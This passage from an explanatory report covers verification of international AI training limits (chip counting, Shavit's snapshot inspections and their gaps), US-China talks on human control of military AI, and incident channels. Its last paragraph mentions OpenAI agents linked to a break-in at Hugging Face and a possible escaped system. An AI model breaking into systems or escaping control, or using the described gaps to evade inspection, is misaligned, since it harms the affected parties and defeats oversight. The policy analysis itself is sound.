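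Better software erodes this advantage as well. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the same capability would take about 32,000 chips after 15 months and 3,200 after 30. Those 3,200 chips would need less than 5 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Newer chips would shrink the installation further. An agreement that relies on finding large data centres would therefore work best in its first few years, unless it also limited research into efficiency, which is much harder to detect.

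Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would check that the records could have produced the snapshots. Inspectors could examine a sample of the chips. If one chip in 100 had been used in a forbidden run, checking 300 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. The method depends on tamper-resistant hardware and does not cover chips that a country never declared.

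Arms control offers examples of success and failure. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, checking what left the gates. The Soviet Union also joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran a vast germ weapons programme in laboratories that looked much like civilian ones. A giant training run resembles the missiles, but a new training method or a stolen copy of a model is more like the germs, because people can hide it in a small space and copy it.

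Inspectors may also learn secrets, such as how to train a better model or where a military data centre is vulnerable. Governments might accept checks on commercial developers but refuse them at military sites, which would leave a large loophole.

### The state of international talks

The United Nations has no inspectors for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue lets governments compare their approaches. Neither covers military AI. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so a binding agreement through the UN looks unlikely.

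An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue's aims include sharing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents.

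Xi told Trump that their countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warning that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendation. An officer involved in a decision has little control over it if he approves every recommendation within two seconds.

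Chips may be the main obstacle to anything stricter. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Verifying limits on training would require China to reveal where its chips are to the United States, which is trying to restrict its supply. China would have little reason to agree unless the United States offered something in return, such as access to some chips under inspection.

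The incident channel requires much less trust, since each government decides what to tell the other. But a government can only share what it knows, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. No federal law requires a developer to report such a breach to the US government as a loss of control. Without such a law, an American warning to China about an escaped system may depend on a company choosing to tell the US government first.
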